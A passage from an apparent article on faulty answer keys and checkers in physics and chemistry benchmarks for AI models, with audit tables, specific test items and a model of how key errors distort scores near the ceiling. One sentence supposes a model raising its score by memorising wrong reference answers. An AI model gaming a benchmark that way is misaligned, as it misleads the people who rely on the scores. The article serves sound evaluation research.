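| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
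| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

#### A twenty-point lead that came from the checker

PHYBench has the clearest case of checking errors distorting a comparison. Gemini led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points before the regrading, and the two were level afterwards. The original rule-based checker compared the structure of the formulas. In one problem, about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$, it gave GPT-5.6-Sol no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which is equal to the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

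If the corrected scores are right, the old checker rejected at least 66% of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct answers to the sound questions, but may have rejected as few as 41% of Gemini's. This is the same problem as in the example of Models A and B, on a larger scale. Anyone who used that benchmark to choose between the two models for physics would have been choosing based on the notation they use.

Chemistry formulas can cause the same problem. A rate law or an equilibrium expression has many equivalent forms, so a checker that compares their structure will give higher scores to models that happen to write them in the same form as the answer key.

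#### Deleting the questions a model fails

On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, removing faulty questions can account for the entire rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score. The model originally earned the equivalent of 95.5 correct answers out of 202. The physicists removed 86 faulty questions, all of which it had failed in an earlier set of runs. If it had also failed all of them in the scored runs, its score on the remaining 116 would have risen to 82.3% without any change in grading, which is higher than the corrected score of 78.7%.

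The 86 questions shouldn't count if they really are faulty, and Ansari and colleagues note that the model often solved such questions correctly although the reference answer was wrong. But the audit can only raise the score, because the physicists didn't review the answers that had been marked correct. In some of those cases, the model may have matched a wrong reference answer, or the checker may have accepted a wrong answer.

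The audit also missed most of the model's occasional mistakes because the physicists hadn't examined questions that it sometimes solved. On the 116 remaining questions, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91.4% at least once in four attempts, but its average over the attempts was only 78.7%. Failures on questions it sometimes solved are more likely to be the model's own, so the 12 model errors in 250 cases understate how often it gets physics wrong.

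#### Repairs and independent answers

CMT-Benchmark gives a fairer comparison. The physicists examined all 50 questions, kept 49 and repaired 29, and Ansari and colleagues used the same checker before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26 points, and its lead over Claude Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2. However, some repairs may have made the questions easier as well as clearer.

Many repairs only add a convention that the question left out. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins but doesn't say which of two standard definitions of spin to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A physicist familiar with the question writer's work might guess correctly, much as a chemistry student guesses that a mole fraction refers to the liquid.

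The CritPt result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The benchmark's official answers are private, so the physicists derived their own. On the 56 questions they examined, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before any repairs, compared with the official 32.3% on all 70. The choice of questions can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed the other 14. Either errors in the official key or checker must be causing many correct answers to be rejected, or the physicists' answers contain mistakes that the model shares. Outsiders can't tell which without the official key.

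#### What the model still got wrong

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of four attempts on 45 questions. In one, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. In another, it concluded that a material was superconducting, although the question allowed a special case in which electrons can't move between sites. In economics, forgetting the budget limit when working out a consumer's demand is the same kind of mistake.

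These failures are much more informative about the model than the original 53% failure rate on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. A developer could use them to write new questions about special cases, for instance, but could learn nothing useful from a list in which most of the failures come from errors in the answer key.

### A chemistry set with few detected errors

Some chemistry benchmarks have fewer faults than Humanity's Last Exam. In *Teach Me After You Learn It*, Zhai and Chen (2026) cleaned the reasoning questions in SciKnowEval, a multiple-choice collection that developers use for both training and testing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 judged each question independently. If both models chose the same option, Zhai and Chen made it the reference answer. If both rejected every option and derived the same answer, that answer replaced the wrong one. Zhai and Chen removed all other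 questions.

| Subject | Training questions | Changed or removed | Test questions | Changed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1,890 | 34 (1.8%) | 210 | 2 (1.0%) |
| Physics | 720 | 196 (27%) | 80 | 30 (38%) |
| All four subjects | 3,901 | 273 (7.0%) | 434 | 33 (7.6%) |

Zhai and Chen's counts show about the same rate of problems in the test questions as in the training questions, although they write that the test questions had far fewer. For physics, the test questions were worse. Some of the faulty questions had lost an answer option during formatting, and part of the question text appeared in its place and was marked as the correct answer.

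With 1% of the chemistry test keys in doubt, wrong keys would lower a perfect model's score by about one point. SciKnowEval's chemistry questions are much easier than those in Humanity's Last Exam, so the contrast between the two fits the idea that a difficulty filter concentrates errors. One SciKnowEval question asks for the molar mass of the amino acid proline, given in SMILES as C1CC(NC1)C(=O)O. The original key was 118.15 g/mol in one version of the question and 122.17 in another. The correct value is about 115.13, which RDKit could have computed.

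The repairs still left the same molecule with two reference values, because the models chose the nearest option, 115.15, in one version and supplied 115.13 in the other.

The low rate for chemistry also depends on the two models not making the same mistakes. Zhai and Chen had 100 questions from the cleaned data checked by nine people, who on average judged 99.3% of the answers correct. But only 2.6% of the cleaned training questions had been changed, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three repairs. The check therefore supports the unchanged answers much more than the repairs.

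### Why failures near the ceiling are mostly false

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the wrong references stay in the key and the checker keeps rejecting some correct answers. A growing share of the recorded failures therefore comes from the benchmark. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, the checker rejects 3% of correct answers, and the model never matches a wrong reference:

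| True accuracy on sound questions | Measured score | Recorded failures caused by the key or checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.1% | 12% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 28% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 62% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 89% |

Checking errors hardly matter for a model that is right half the time. But when a model's true accuracy improves from 95% to 99%, it makes four-fifths fewer mistakes, and its score rises by less than four points. Another model that stayed at 95% accuracy could raise its score as much by memorising three-quarters of the wrong reference answers.

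Models had already neared the ceiling on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Leading models scored above 90% on it by the time Phan and colleagues wrote their exam, and other researchers had re-annotated some of its questions, as MMLU-Redux, to find out how many of the remaining failures were real model errors. Developers responded to high scores mainly by writing harder exams. But harder questions are harder to verify, so models can reach the ceiling on the new benchmarks at much lower scores. With 18% of the reference answers wrong, a model could be near the ceiling at 80%.

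When scores are close to the maximum, however, it becomes practical to audit every failure. A model that scores 91.2% on 1,000 chemistry questions has 88 failures. At 15 minutes each, one chemist could review them in 22 hours, and an economist could do the same for an economics benchmark. The auditor should also examine a random sample of the accepted answers, ideally without seeing the key first, because reviewing only the failures would miss wrong answers that were marked correct and inflated the score.
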